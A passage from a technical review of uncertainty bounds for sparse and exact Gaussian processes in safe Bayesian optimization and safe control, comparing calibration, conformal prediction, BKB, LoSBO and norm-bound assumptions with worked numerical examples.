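The time saved is also less impressive than it looks. Factorizing a 200 × 200 matrix takes about 27 microseconds on the processor assumed earlier, so most of the 66.5 seconds must have been spent on something else, probably fitting the kernel's parameters. With those parameters fixed, as the exact band requires, an exact GP with 200 observations would easily keep up with a process that takes one sample per second.

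The choice of kernel affected coverage as much as the number of inducing points did. On the polynomial system, 95% intervals covered 34% of the test points with a squared exponential kernel, 27% with a Matérn-3/2 kernel and 74.5% with a Matérn-5/2 kernel. A quadratic kernel, which matches the true function, covered all of them. On tank 2, the squared exponential kernel covered 54.3% and the Matérn-3/2 kernel covered 99.9%.

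### The calibration step and the zero violations

Tonini and colleagues correct intervals that are too narrow by multiplying the standard deviation by a factor of at least 1. They choose the factor so that intervals of 1.96 standard deviations contain at least 95% of a separate validation set. They state that this preserves the guarantee if the validation data are separate and the factor changes only between runs. Widening a valid band keeps it valid, but a band that is invalid at some inputs may still be invalid there after the correction.

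The paper gives the usual formula for β, with a norm bound and an information gain, but its experiments use β = 2.54 for the polynomial system and 2.80 for the tanks' first certificate. These values equal √(2 ln(1/δ)) for δ = 0.04 and δ = 0.02, a formula that bounds a single normally distributed prediction and lacks the terms that make the band uniform.

No run with the safety condition violated a constraint. On the polynomial system, the certified set grew by 27.7% over 12 rounds of exploration. On the tanks, all water levels stayed between the limits of 45% and 87% during five rounds, which took about 2,000 seconds. Without the safety condition, the level in the third tank briefly fell to 44.8%.

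In the first three rounds on the polynomial system, however, the 95% intervals covered only 37% of the test points, yet the learner still had no violations. The controller must therefore have had other safety margins, so the absence of violations is weak evidence that the error band is reliable. With only twelve rounds, the result is also consistent with a violation rate of up to 22% per round, even if the rounds were independent.

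Tonini and colleagues warn that the certificates "may become unreliable" if coverage is below 95% and the user does not correct it. They recommend checking coverage repeatedly and choosing β cautiously. They also note that their guarantee applies to single steps and does not account for the risk accumulated over a run.

### Average coverage is not a uniform bound

Average coverage does not show where the band fails. Suppose the press has 1,000 candidate gains, 100 of them unsafe, and the band has 95% coverage, so it fails at 50 gains. If all 50 are unsafe and the band's lower edge is above zero at each of them, the learner will certify half of the unsafe gains. A safe explorer is more likely to choose inputs where the band is too high than a learner that chooses at random, because it selects actions with a high lower edge.

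Higher coverage soon takes too much data to check. If the learner divides δ = 0.01 among 1,000 gains, the lower edge at each gain must have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. With normally distributed errors, this requires a multiplier of about 4.3 instead of 1.96. Confirming that failure rate from data alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 independent held-out readings with no failures.

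Sensor noise can also hide a band that is too narrow. Held-out readings contain noise, so a fair check compares them with intervals that include the noise variance. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.1, the model reports a standard deviation of 0.001 for f, and its errors in f are typically 0.02. The band for f is 20 times too narrow, but the 95% intervals for readings still contain more than 94% of the readings.

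### Held-out data come from the wrong place

A safe explorer can collect data only from actions it has already certified, so its held-out data come from inside the safe set. Its next action may be at the edge of that set, where the model has less data. In the SoR example, with one measurement at 0, the reported standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.4 at x = 0.1 and by a factor of about 900 at x = 3, where variance starvation has set in. A correction factor based on readings near 0 would be far too small at 3.

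Statisticians can sometimes correct for differences between calibration data and future data by reweighting the calibration data. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, give the example of a drug study that calibrates its predictions at one hospital and then treats older patients at another. The method gives more weight to the older patients in the calibration data. Each weight is the probability of a patient's characteristics at the second hospital divided by their probability at the first. The denominator is zero for an action the explorer has never been allowed to try, so reweighting cannot supply the missing information.

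### Adjusting the band after every trial

The best reply to these objections is to test the model on the actions the learner takes. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) does this with a version of SafeOpt that adjusts β after every trial. Conformal prediction methods set the width of a model's intervals according to its past errors. Here the errors are constraint violations, and the user sets a limit α on the fraction of the T trials that may be unsafe.

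The algorithm keeps a score Δ, which starts at a value Δ₁ below 1. After an unsafe trial, Δ rises by η(1 − a), and after a safe one it falls by ηa. The user chooses the step size η, and the rate a is slightly lower than α:

a = (αT − 1 − (1 − Δ₁)/η) / (T − 1)

If Δ is between 0 and 1, β is the multiplier at which an interval contains a normally distributed value with probability Δ. If Δ is 0 or less, β is 0. If Δ is 1 or more, β is infinite, and the learner may take only the actions the user knew to be safe at the start.

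For example, suppose T = 100, α = 0.05, η = 2 and Δ₁ = 0, which gives a = 0.035. The learner starts with β = 0, so it uses the mean with no safety margin. If the first trial is unsafe, Δ rises to 1.93, and the learner must use known safe actions for the next 14 trials. It then resumes exploring with β = 1.9. If no further trial is unsafe, β returns to zero after 14 more trials.

The proof uses only Δ and its update rule. An unsafe trial can occur only while Δ is below 1, so Δ always stays below 1 + η(1 − a). Since Δ rises with every violation, this bound limits the number of violations to αT. The proof does not involve the kernel, B or the accuracy of the GP, so the guarantee would also hold for a sparse GP with far too little variance. A poor model makes the learner spend more time on its known safe actions.

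In simulations with exact GPs, Zhang and colleagues compared the conformal method with standard SafeOpt. When they gave both a length scale three times too long, SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for much of a 50-trial run, although its target was zero. The conformal method stayed within its 30% limit and found a better solution. With the correct kernel and a valid norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations.

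This guarantee assumes that the learner can tell whether each trial was safe. A second version handles noisy readings by counting a trial as unsafe whenever its reading is below a positive cut-off, and the violation limit then holds with probability 1 − δ. For 100 trials, δ = 0.01 and normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1, the cut-off is 0.37. An action with a true margin of 0.3 would count as unsafe about three times in four, which makes the learner very cautious.

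*Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) tests a related method with approximate GPs. The method predicts the next value of a control barrier function and subtracts a margin based on past prediction errors. In simulations of a mobile robot and a pendulum, controllers using an exact GP, random Fourier features or quadrature features had no violations in ten repetitions of 50 episodes each. On the pendulum, the lowest value of the barrier function was 0.34 with the exact GP and 0.009 with quadrature features, so the pendulum came much closer to the safety limit with the approximate model.

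Zhou and colleagues claim in a theorem that the margin is large enough with probability 1 − α at each step. The proof uses a result for exchangeable errors, whose order carries no information. A learner's errors are not exchangeable in general, because earlier results determine where it goes next. Adaptive methods of this kind control the average error rate over a long run. Zhou and colleagues' design also has no known safe action to fall back on when the model fails.

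### What a limit on the violation rate permits

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee permits up to αT unsafe trials. With α = 0.05, the owner of the press could crack five frames in 100 trials without violating the guarantee. The limit applies regardless of how serious the violations are. The rule also lowers β after a run of safe trials, so the learner explores less cautiously until a violation occurs.

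Whether occasional violations are acceptable depends on the application. In one test, Zhang and colleagues recommend films and count a rating below 4 out of 5 as unsafe. An occasional bad recommendation does little harm there. Avery and colleagues discuss a trial of a blood-pressure drug with α = 0.01, where a violation means a patient does worse than under standard care by more than a set tolerance. With 1,000 patients, this α would permit ten violations.

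The limit also cannot be strict enough to rule out violations. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for every α above zero, but the proof requires a ≥ 0, and therefore αT > 1. With a smaller α, a single unsafe action on the first trial would exceed the limit.

A learner could combine this method with a proved band. The conformal proof requires only that the learner return to its known safe actions whenever Δ reaches 1, so at all other times it can use any β, including one from a theorem. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the learner takes no unsafe action with probability at least 1 − δ. If they are false, the number of violations still cannot exceed αT, provided the learner can survive and observe each one.

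## Whether the proofs cover data gathered by a safe explorer

A safe explorer chooses each action based on its earlier noisy readings. If the proof of a confidence band assumes data collected in some other way, the band does not guarantee that the explorer's actions are safe, however accurate the approximation is.

### What a safety proof needs from the band

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) bases the safety of such a learner on a single event, that every true function lies inside its confidence band. If this event occurs, no trial violates a constraint, whatever rule the learner uses to choose among the certified parameters.

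The paper's algorithm, SafeCtrlBO, uses this freedom to reduce computation. To find inputs that might enlarge the safe set, SafeOpt computes how a reading at each safe candidate would affect each uncertified one. SafeCtrlBO replaces this step with an approximation based on the boundary of the safe set. If this approximation is poor, exploration is slower but just as safe, whereas a poor approximation of the band itself could make exploration unsafe.

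A band can support the safety proof if it meets four conditions:

- It holds at every input at once.
- It holds after every trial. A band with a 1% failure probability at one fixed n gives no guarantee over 1,000 trials, because the failure probabilities could add up to more than 1.
- It allows inputs that depend on earlier noise.
- The learner can compute its width from the data and from constants that the engineer has chosen or assumed.

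All the bands in the table need a norm bound B, a noise limit R and a fixed kernel.

| Band | Every input | Every trial | Adaptive data | Computable width | Kernel | Extra randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | yes | yes | yes | yes | any | none |
| BKB | yes | up to a fixed T | yes | yes, but loose | any bounded | draw of inducing points |
| Vakili and colleagues, interval | one input or a finite list | one fixed n | no | yes | any bounded | none if the learner computes λ_max |
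| Vakili and colleagues, corollary | yes | one fixed n | no | one constant unspecified | squared exponential, Matérn with ν > 1 | none if the learner computes λ_max |
| DTF-GP | yes | yes | yes | yes | periodic version of the squared exponential | none |
| Full mean, variance from a subset | yes | yes | yes | yes | any | none |
| Sparse GP with measured trace (derived below) | yes | yes | yes | yes | any | none |

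### Whether the 2026 band was the first uniform one

Jagdt and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that, to their knowledge, no existing scalable GP provided uniform uncertainty bounds. They acknowledge convergence results and pointwise error bounds for inducing-point methods, citing the 2020 paper by Burt and colleagues. They cite neither BKB nor the work of Vakili and colleagues.

The corollary in the table and BKB's band are both counterexamples. The corollary holds uniformly over inputs, but it would not suit a predictive controller because it excludes adaptively chosen data. BKB's band comes much closer to what a controller needs. A theorem in the appendix of the 2019 paper shows that the true function lies inside an ellipsoid in every round, for inputs that the learner has chosen itself.

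The 2026 paper also overstates the lack of guarantees for quadrature Fourier features. It acknowledges bounds on the kernel error but not on the posterior. But in 2019, Chowdhury and Gopalan bounded the effect of a small kernel error on the posterior, and Calandriello and colleagues described the approximation as uniformly accurate.

The paper adds a band with no random draw and no fixed horizon. It also adds a safety proof for a complete predictive controller that uses an approximate GP.

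### BKB's finite list of actions is not essential

Calandriello and colleagues assume a finite list of actions, but their proof does not need one. Many bandit proofs do, because they divide δ among the actions. This proof uses a single ellipsoid that contains the true function's weights, and the band at each x follows from it, so one event covers every input, even in a continuous range. The accuracy of the inducing points is a property of matrices and does not depend on the number of actions either.

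The finite list of actions matters in two other places. BKB must find the action with the highest score, which is NP-hard in general over a continuous range. The paper also cites a noise inequality that extends easily only to finite lists, and for infinite ones it refers readers to a version with slightly worse constants. The inequality behind the exact band, from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis, covers infinite lists without worsening the constants.

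A safe explorer depends less on the search than an optimizer does. Missing the best certified action reduces its performance but not its safety, which depends only on the lower confidence bound at the action it is about to take.

The proof also works without a fixed horizon T if the learner replaces T with the current round t in the formula for q̄, which sets how many inducing points BKB keeps. The published argument then bounds the probability that the first inaccurate draw occurs in round t by 4t · (δ/4t)^2.25. Over an unlimited run, these bounds add up to less than δ.

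### A safe rule from BKB's band

Amani and colleagues restrict GP-UCB to actions whose lower edge clears the threshold, using an exact GP. Putting BKB's band in its place gives the rule

S_t = { x : μ̃(x) − β̃σ̃(x) ≥ h } ∪ S_{t−1}

where S_0 again holds the actions known to be safe. Within S_t, the learner may try the action with the highest upper edge for performance. A brief search found no published safe version of BKB with a proof, so the argument here is a derivation from the published parts, not an established theorem.

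BKB chooses its first action at random, so a safe version must start from S_0 instead. The rest of the band's proof still holds when inputs are restricted to S_t, because it only requires the learner to fix each input before that trial's noise and the coin flips that follow, and S_t depends only on the past.

Safety then requires that every draw of inducing points is accurate and that the accumulated noise stays within its bound. If both hold, f(x) ≥ μ̃(x) − β̃σ̃(x) ≥ h for every action x that enters S_t, in every round.

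The published theorem gives a total failure probability of δ, but its proof allows δ for the draws and another δ for the noise. A certificate should allow δ/2 for each. With T = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1/2, this raises the required q̄ only slightly, from 929 to 979. If there are several safety functions, the learner must also divide the noise's δ/2 among them.

The learner can even remove the draw from the certificate by measuring the trace of K − Q, as in the section on BKB. Let s = tr(K − Q)/σ_n². Combining BKB's ellipsoid with the determinant bound from the section on variational posteriors gives

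β̃ = B(1 + √s) + (R/σ_n) √( ln det(I + Q/σ_n²) + s + 2 ln(1/δ) )

This confidence band holds at every input and after every trial, for adaptively chosen data and any inducing points. A poor random draw of inducing points makes the band wider but still valid, so the failure probability δ only has to account for the noise. The same formula applies to an ordinary variational sparse GP with a fixed kernel.

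With B = 2, R = σ_n, δ = 0.01 and a log-determinant of 20, the multiplier is 9.5 if s = 1, compared with 7.4 for the exact GP. The multiplier rises to 33 if s = 100. The user therefore needs enough inducing points to keep s close to 1, which is much easier for a squared exponential kernel than for a rough Matérn kernel.

### What the approximation costs in trials

A lemma by Amani and colleagues shows that the learner is sure to certify an action x if its true value is m above the threshold and 2βσ(x) ≤ m. The factor 2 arises because the mean may be too low by as much as βσ(x), and the rule subtracts another βσ(x). The same argument works for the sparse band, with β̃ and σ̃ in place of β and σ.

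When sensor noise is the main source of uncertainty, the required number of trials grows with the square of the band's width. With ε = 1/2, BKB's standard deviation can be up to 1.73 times the exact one, which can triple the number of trials, and the larger multiplier increases it further. The next table uses the example above, with BKB's estimate of d_eff at 5 after 1,000 trials.

| Band | Multiplier | Largest σ̃/σ | Trials if σ̃ = σ | Trials in the worst case |
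|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 7.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse GP, measured trace, s = 1 | 9.5 | 1.62 | 1.6 times | 4.3 times |
| BKB, published multiplier | 25.6 | 1.73 | 12 times | 36 times |

The worst case cannot occur at an inducing point. It also cannot occur early in a BKB run with the required q̄, while BKB still keeps all the data.

Later, the larger standard deviation can affect untried actions, which a safe explorer must certify to make progress. Suppose the press's margin at gain 2 is known to be 1.5 and the multiplier is 6. The exact GP certifies gains up to 0.25 higher, but a standard deviation 1.73 times as large would reduce this step to 0.14. More trials at gain 2 would not help, because the remaining uncertainty does not come from noise. The learner would need about 1.7 times as many steps to cover the same distance.

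### Parts of the regret argument that do not carry over

BKB's regret proof compares each action with the best candidate, so it applies to the safe version once the learner has certified the best action that has margin m. Until then, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of trials. The regret bound of Amani and colleagues has a separate term for such loss during an initial phase, when the learner samples at random from a known safe set. If readings from that set provide too little information about the best action, the learner cannot certify it in this phase, however long the phase lasts.

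A safe explorer cannot use two techniques that help an optimizer. The first deals with an unknown norm bound B, for which Calandriello and colleagues note that standard guess-and-double techniques apply. The optimizer starts with a small guess and doubles it when the results show that it was too small. Wrong guesses add to the regret, but the number of doublings is limited, which limits the total regret.

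On the press, one wrong guess of B could crack the frame. Suppose the kernel and noise are those from the first section and the margin is 1.5 at gain 2 but −0.1 at gain 2.2. A function with these values must have a norm of at least 8.1. The learner guesses B = 2 and measures 1.5 at gain 2, which is consistent with its guess. It then certifies every gain up to 2.24 as safe and may try 2.2 next. If it does, it will overload the press before it has any evidence that it should double B. Fiedler and colleagues warn that heuristics in the confidence bounds of real implementations invalidate all safety guarantees, and a guessed B is such a heuristic.

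The other device is BKB's self-correction. BKB repeats an action whose value it has overestimated until that action becomes an inducing point. If the action is unsafe, each repetition violates the safety constraint, so the safe rule needs either the required q̄ or a measured trace.

### Using a regret-type bound to prove safety

The counting argument behind regret bounds can sometimes prove safety, although low regret does not itself imply safety. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, by Capone and colleagues, uses the argument to prove safety for a controller with an exact GP and no backup controller.

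The controller normally applies the input closest to the desired one whose lower confidence bound satisfies a control-barrier condition. If no input qualifies, it applies the one with the highest upper bound, takes a reading and updates the model. The paper assumes that some input always satisfies the true condition with a margin of ε. So whenever no input qualifies, the confidence band at the applied input must be wider than ε/2. Each reading there yields at least a fixed amount of information, so the controller can lack a qualifying input only a limited number of times.

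For a machine with one state variable, N readings are enough if

N > 32 β² L² γ_N / ( ε² ln(1 + 1/σ_n²) )

where L limits how steeply the barrier function can change. The machine stays safe if it cannot reach the boundary of the safe set while the controller takes these readings. This requires a short sampling interval. The theorem as printed has that inequality the wrong way round, although the text correctly asks for a high sampling frequency.

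If γ_N = 10, B = 2, σ_n = 0.1, δ = 0.01, ε = 1 and the limits on the machine's rates of change are all 1, the controller needs about 450 readings, at intervals of at most 2.2 milliseconds. With ε = 0.1, it needs 45,000 readings at intervals of about 2 microseconds, far too fast for most sensors.

In this setting, a wider band can make the controller lose its safety guarantee as well as performance. If a sparse GP multiplied the number of readings by 4.3, as in the worst case above, the interval for ε = 1 would fall to about half a millisecond. The approximation would also save little time, since an exact GP with 450 readings computes a variance in about 2 microseconds on the processor assumed earlier.

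The argument also has the same limitation as BKB's regret bound. Because β² grows with γ_N, the right-hand side of the condition grows roughly as γ_N². For a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and three or more variables, there may be no N that satisfies the condition.

### Collecting data in batches inside a fixed safe set

The interval of Vakili and colleagues excludes adaptively chosen data, but a safe explorer can still use it by working in batches, as the optimizer S-BPE does:

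1. Fix the current safe set S and the length of the batch.
2. Repeatedly try the action in S with the largest σ̃, computed only from this batch's inputs. Choose the inducing points from the same inputs.
3. At the end of the batch, compute the mean and add every action whose lower edge is at least h to S.
4. Discard the readings, keep the enlarged S and start the next batch.

As in S-BPE, no choice within a batch depends on that batch's noise. If the noise is independent between trials, the theorem applies to each batch separately. The learner must divide δ among the batches and candidate actions, but safety depends only on the lower side of the interval, so δ need not cover the upper side. The first phase of Amani and colleagues' algorithm also chooses actions without depending on their noise, because it samples at random from a fixed safe set. This batch method is also derived here rather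 than taken from S-BPE, which only removes candidates.

The batch method's advantage is that its multiplier contains no determinant. With 10 batches, 1,000 candidates, B = 2, R = σ_n, δ = 0.01 and λ_max = σ_n², the tightened version of this multiplier is 9.3. The sparse band with a measured trace has a multiplier of 9.5 when the log-determinant is 20, so the batch method gains almost nothing. When the log-determinant is 100, the sparse band's multiplier is 14.5, and it needs about 2.4 times as many readings as the batch method to reach the same width.

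Discarding data can easily cancel this improvement. An optimizer like S-BPE needs only a handful of batches because each one covers all the remaining candidates, but a safe explorer can extend its set by only one step per batch. On the press, with steps of about 0.25, going from gain 2 to gain 4 would take at least eight batches, and each would start without data. The learner can reduce the waste by measuring mainly near the edge of S. To choose these inputs, it may use the current batch's variances and the means from earlier batches, but not the current batch's mean.

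The batch method suits tuning, where an engineer can fix a list of experiments in advance. In a moving machine, a disturbance that affects one reading can also change the state at which the controller takes the next one, so the controller needs a confidence band that is valid for adaptively collected data.

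## Whether approximation is the weakest link in the certificate

Even an exact GP can certify an unsafe action if the norm bound B, the kernel or the noise limit is wrong. But sparse methods can make these assumptions harder to satisfy.

### Exact GPs with a guessed multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues (2024) report that every earlier SafeOpt implementation they knew of replaced the theorem's β with a heuristic. To test the common choice of β = 2, they generated 100 random functions with norm 10 from the space of a squared exponential kernel. For each function, they created 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings, ran an exact GP with the correct kernel on each data set, and checked whether the band with β = 2 contained the whole function.

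On average across functions, the band failed on 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, close to the largest value possible with that average, so the band must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. The readings came from only a quarter of the range that the team checked. Far from the data, the band extends about 2 on either side of zero, but a function with norm 10 can reach 10.

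They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. The true norm was again 10, and δ was 0.01 wherever they used the theorem. Performance is how far the best action found lies above the safety threshold, as a share of the highest possible value.

| Multiplier | Runs that could not start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
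| β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| Theorem with B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| Theorem with B = 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Theorem with B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

The failure rate of more than 25% quoted in the first section is therefore for the worst of the 100 functions, and the average is much lower. But with B = 2.5, the average is below the permitted 1% even though one function led to an unsafe action in more than 13% of its runs.

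With the true norm, the theorem kept all million runs safe, although δ allowed about 10,000 failures. It also prevented nearly a third of the runs from starting.

### No experiment can confirm the norm bound

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* states that a reliable B cannot currently be derived from engineering knowledge. Fiedler and colleagues had reviewed the known formulas for the norm in their 2024 paper and found none that helped. For a stationary kernel, for example, the norm is a weighted integral over the function's frequencies, but few engineers know the frequency content of a safety margin they have not measured.

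Measurements can show that the norm bound B is too small, but they cannot show that it is large enough, because a narrow dip between two tried inputs can raise the norm by any amount while leaving every reading almost unchanged. Choosing a very large B is also impractical, since setting it to twice the true norm stopped two thirds of the runs from starting.

Two algorithms estimate the norm from data instead. *PACSBO* (2024) still assumes that the function belongs to the kernel's function space but does not require a known bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives statistical guarantees for such an estimate, proves that the resulting algorithm is safe, and reports tests on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum. Because of the problem with narrow dips, any guarantee of this kind must also assume something about which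 functions are plausible. That assumption may be easier to defend than a guessed B, but the readings alone cannot confirm it.

### A safe set that does not use the GP

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), removes B from the safety argument. It requires a Lipschitz constant L, as the original SafeOpt does, and a number E that the noise never exceeds in magnitude. After a reading y at input x′, the safe set becomes

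S_t = S_{t−1} ∪ { x : y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h }

The guarantee holds because the true value at x′ is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most L|x − x′| between x′ and x. It is deterministic, so it has no failure probability, and it does not depend on how the learner chose its inputs.

This safe set does not depend on the GP. The GP is used only to choose which safe action to try next, so the user can tune β freely, even during a run. Replacing the exact GP with a sparse one that has severe variance starvation could make exploration less efficient, but not unsafe.

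The rule can also be less cautious than the GP band. On the press, a norm of at most 2 and a length scale of 1 imply a slope of at most 2. If the noise never exceeds 0.1, then after a reading of 1.5 at gain 2, LoSBO certifies gains from 1.3 to 2.7, while the exact band certifies only about 1.76 to 2.24. In the simulations, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, almost always started and reached a performance of 91%, compared with 82% for SafeOpt with the true norm.

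These results depend on a valid L. In the simulations, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the steepest slope from the true function and added 10%, which an engineer could not do in practice. Physical knowledge or a detailed simulation may supply a bound on the slope, and engineers understand slopes better than RKHS norms. But estimating L from trials would require those trials to be safe before L is known. The theorem also requires a noise bound E, so it does not cover normally distributed noise, which is unbounded.

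LoSBO is also not guaranteed to explore the whole reachable region. The LoSBO paper suggests that it may get stuck in unusual cases, but reports no instance of this.

### Newer bounds for exact GPs

Other researchers have kept the norm bound and tried to tighten the band or allow other kinds of noise. The exact band multiplies both B and its noise term by σ(x), which is large wherever there are no data. But the noise enters the prediction only through the weights w(x) of the readings, and these are small far from the data. In May 2026, *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* therefore separated the two parts:

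|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B √(σ²(x) − σ_n²‖w(x)‖²) + (noise term)

For sub-Gaussian noise, the noise term is R‖w(x)‖ times a factor that grows slowly with the number of points in a grid over the inputs, plus a small allowance for the gaps between grid points. On the press, with a search range of 4 and a fine grid, the factor is about 6.3, so the first trial certifies gains up to about 2.4 instead of 2.24.

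The same method covers correlated noise and sub-exponential noise, which has heavier tails than normal noise. If the user knows only the noise variance, the factor grows with the square root of the number of grid points, which makes the band very wide.

The paper also tests its bounds on a control problem with one state variable. The controller has to keep the next state above a limit even though part of the dynamics is unknown. The success rate is the share of 1,000 test states at which the controller can find an input that satisfies the constraint for every function in the band. With sub-exponential noise and 1,000 readings, the success rate was 71.6% for the new bound and 0% for both the variance-only bound and the 2019 bound of Chowdhury and Gopalan.

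This benchmark also shows how easy it is to choose an invalid B. The unknown part is f(x) = exp(−x²) sin(10x), and the controller uses B = 1. The value of f is about 0.98 at x = 0.157 and −0.98 at x = −0.157, and the kernel's length scale makes these points almost uncorrelated. Any function with those two values has a norm of at least 1.38, and the norm of f over the whole line is about 2.4. Comparing the bounds is still informative because they all used the same B, but the theorem does not certify the resulting controllers.

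Like the interval of Vakili and colleagues, the theorem assumes the inputs are fixed in advance, so it does not cover a safe explorer's data. The paper has no sparse version of the band. An appendix covers only functions that a known, finite set of features can represent exactly, so it does not account for projection error.

*Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2024) uses a similar split for noise that never exceeds a limit E. The noise term is E‖w(x)‖√(2 ln(2/δ)) in the probabilistic bound and E Σ|wᵢ(x)| in the deterministic one. Both bounds also reduce the norm term by subtracting from B² the part of the norm that the readings account for.

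In their simplest example, a linear function of two variables, the average probabilistic bound was 0.57, compared with 5.72 for Abbasi-Yadkori's band. The comparison overstates the improvement, because they replaced the log-determinant in the older band with an upper bound that grows in proportion to n.

Reed and colleagues also used the bounds to certify a simulated pendulum with a barrier function. Over ten steps, the probabilistic bound gives a safety probability of 99.9%, with 95% confidence. The deterministic bound gives 23%, and the older deterministic bound that Gutierrez and Hoagg use gives 0%. The barrier needs a bound that holds throughout a region, which the deterministic bound behind the 23% does, but the probabilistic theorem covers only one input at a time. They take the largest probabilistic bound in the region, but this does not solve the problem, because different noise values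 can cause failures at different inputs.

For large data sets, Reed and colleagues suggest training a neural network kernel on all the data and conditioning on a small subset. They do not derive a bound for a sparse posterior. For the deterministic bound, one follows from the steps in Vakili and colleagues' proof. If v(x) holds the weights of the readings in the DTC mean, then

|f(x) − μ̃(x)| ≤ B √(σ̃²(x) − σ_n²‖v(x)‖²) + B√λ_max ‖v(x)‖ + E Σ|vᵢ(x)|

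This bound holds for all inputs and for adaptively chosen data, because nothing in it is random. It still requires B, and it is as conservative about noise as other deterministic bounds.

In *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, Liu and Kok (2026) try to avoid the posterior variance. Chaining bounds the maximum of a random function by approximating each input with a sequence of nearby reference points and adding up how much the function could change from one point to the next. Their main theorem bounds the expected maximum of a GP over a set of inputs, but a learner cannot determine from this bound which actions are safe.

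A second theorem bounds the difference between f's value at a single input and its value at a nearby reference point. The paper's algorithm, however, centres its interval on the average of the noisy readings in the surrounding region. The theorem does not cover the error in that average, so it does not prove that the interval contains f's value.

Liu and Kok compared their intervals with those of earlier methods on one synthetic and five real data sets, and theirs had the best combined score for coverage and width at single inputs. Coverage here is an average over held-out data, so the limits discussed earlier apply. Liu and Kok do not extend the method to sparse GPs.

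### Sparse fitting can bias the noise and the length scale

In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues noted that guarantees for GPs usually ignore both wrong kernel parameters and sparse approximations. The two problems are connected because many users choose the kernel parameters by maximizing the sparse model's objective.

Bauer and colleagues explain why the variational objective favours too much noise. The matrix Q has rank at most m, so the model has to treat any variation in the other n − m directions as noise. The penalty tr(K − Q)/(2σ_n²) also shrinks as σ_n grows.

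The same penalty favors a longer length scale, because each inducing point then accounts for more of the variance around it. With σ_n = 0.1, a reading one unit away from the only inducing point adds 32 to the penalty if the length scale is 1, but only 11 if it is 2. Other parts of the objective can outweigh this effect when the data clearly show a short length scale.

Dropping the penalty would not help, because the objective would then be that of DTC, which can greatly overestimate how well the model explains the data. *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* describes the variational version as more robust to overfitting for this reason.

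A length scale that is too long is dangerous because it makes the model overconfident between and beyond the readings. In their 2021 paper, Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions with a length scale of 0.2 and gave an exact GP a length scale of 0.5. For 6 of the 50 functions, the band failed more often than δ = 0.01 allows. They found no such cases when they generated the functions differently, so a simulation can miss the problem.

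The 2024 study set the length scale of a Matérn kernel four times too long. It reports unsafe actions in 12.57% of all runs but in 9.43% of runs for the worst function. The two figures cannot both be right, since an average cannot exceed the maximum, but even the lower one is nine times the permitted rate.

A shorter length scale is safer, but not automatically safe. According to a proposition in the 2021 paper, the band remains valid unchanged if the model's length scale is too short. But a smooth function can have a larger norm in the space of the shorter length scale, so with one input variable the user must multiply B by the square root of the ratio of the true length scale to the model's. This factor is 1.6 for a true value of 0.5 and a model value of 0.2. The same paper derives a band that allows for a wrong kernel, but its average width in the tests was about 96, while the paper's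 example function is bounded between −2 and 2.

FITC has the opposite bias. If the user sets the noise limit R equal to a fitted σ_n near zero, the noise term in the band is far too small. Adding inducing points does not necessarily help. Bauer and colleagues started FITC at the exact solution, with an inducing point at each of 100 observations. The optimizer improved FITC's objective by moving away from this solution and placing many of the points on top of each other.

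Users can avoid these biases by fitting the kernel with an exact GP on a few hundred safe readings before the run, then keeping it fixed. With 500 readings, each factorization takes about 0.4 milliseconds on the processor assumed earlier. The usual uncertainty about the kernel remains, and even an exact GP can have very poor coverage with the wrong kernel, as Tonini and colleagues found.

The approximation can also change which function needs a norm bound. If a method replaces the kernel everywhere, as SoR does, the true function f usually lies outside the new function space and has no norm there. The user must then bound both the norm of a nearby function inside the space and that function's distance from f. DTC with a measured trace keeps the original kernel and B, but B also appears in its projection term, so an error in B affects the band twice.

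### An error budget for one action

The sparse band with a measured trace shows how these problems combine. As before, s is tr(K − Q)/σ_n². The half-width of the band at x is the sum of three terms:

- the norm term, Bσ̃(x);
- the noise term, (R/σ_n) √( ln det(I + Q/σ_n²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ) σ̃(x);
- the approximation term, which is B√s σ̃(x) plus a smaller amount for the effect of s on the determinant.

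The next table uses invented numbers. The action has a predicted margin of 1.2 kN, σ̃ is 0.1, R = σ_n, δ = 0.01 and the log-determinant of I + Q/σ_n² is 20. The learner certifies the action if the half-width is at most 1.2.

| Case | B | s | Norm | Noise | Approximation | Half-width | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small norm, many inducing points | 2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.76 | yes |
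| Large norm, many inducing points | 20 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 2.74 | no |
| Small norm, too few inducing points | 2 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 2.60 | 3.34 | no |
| Large norm, moderate approximation | 20 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.54 | 2.01 | 4.55 | no |

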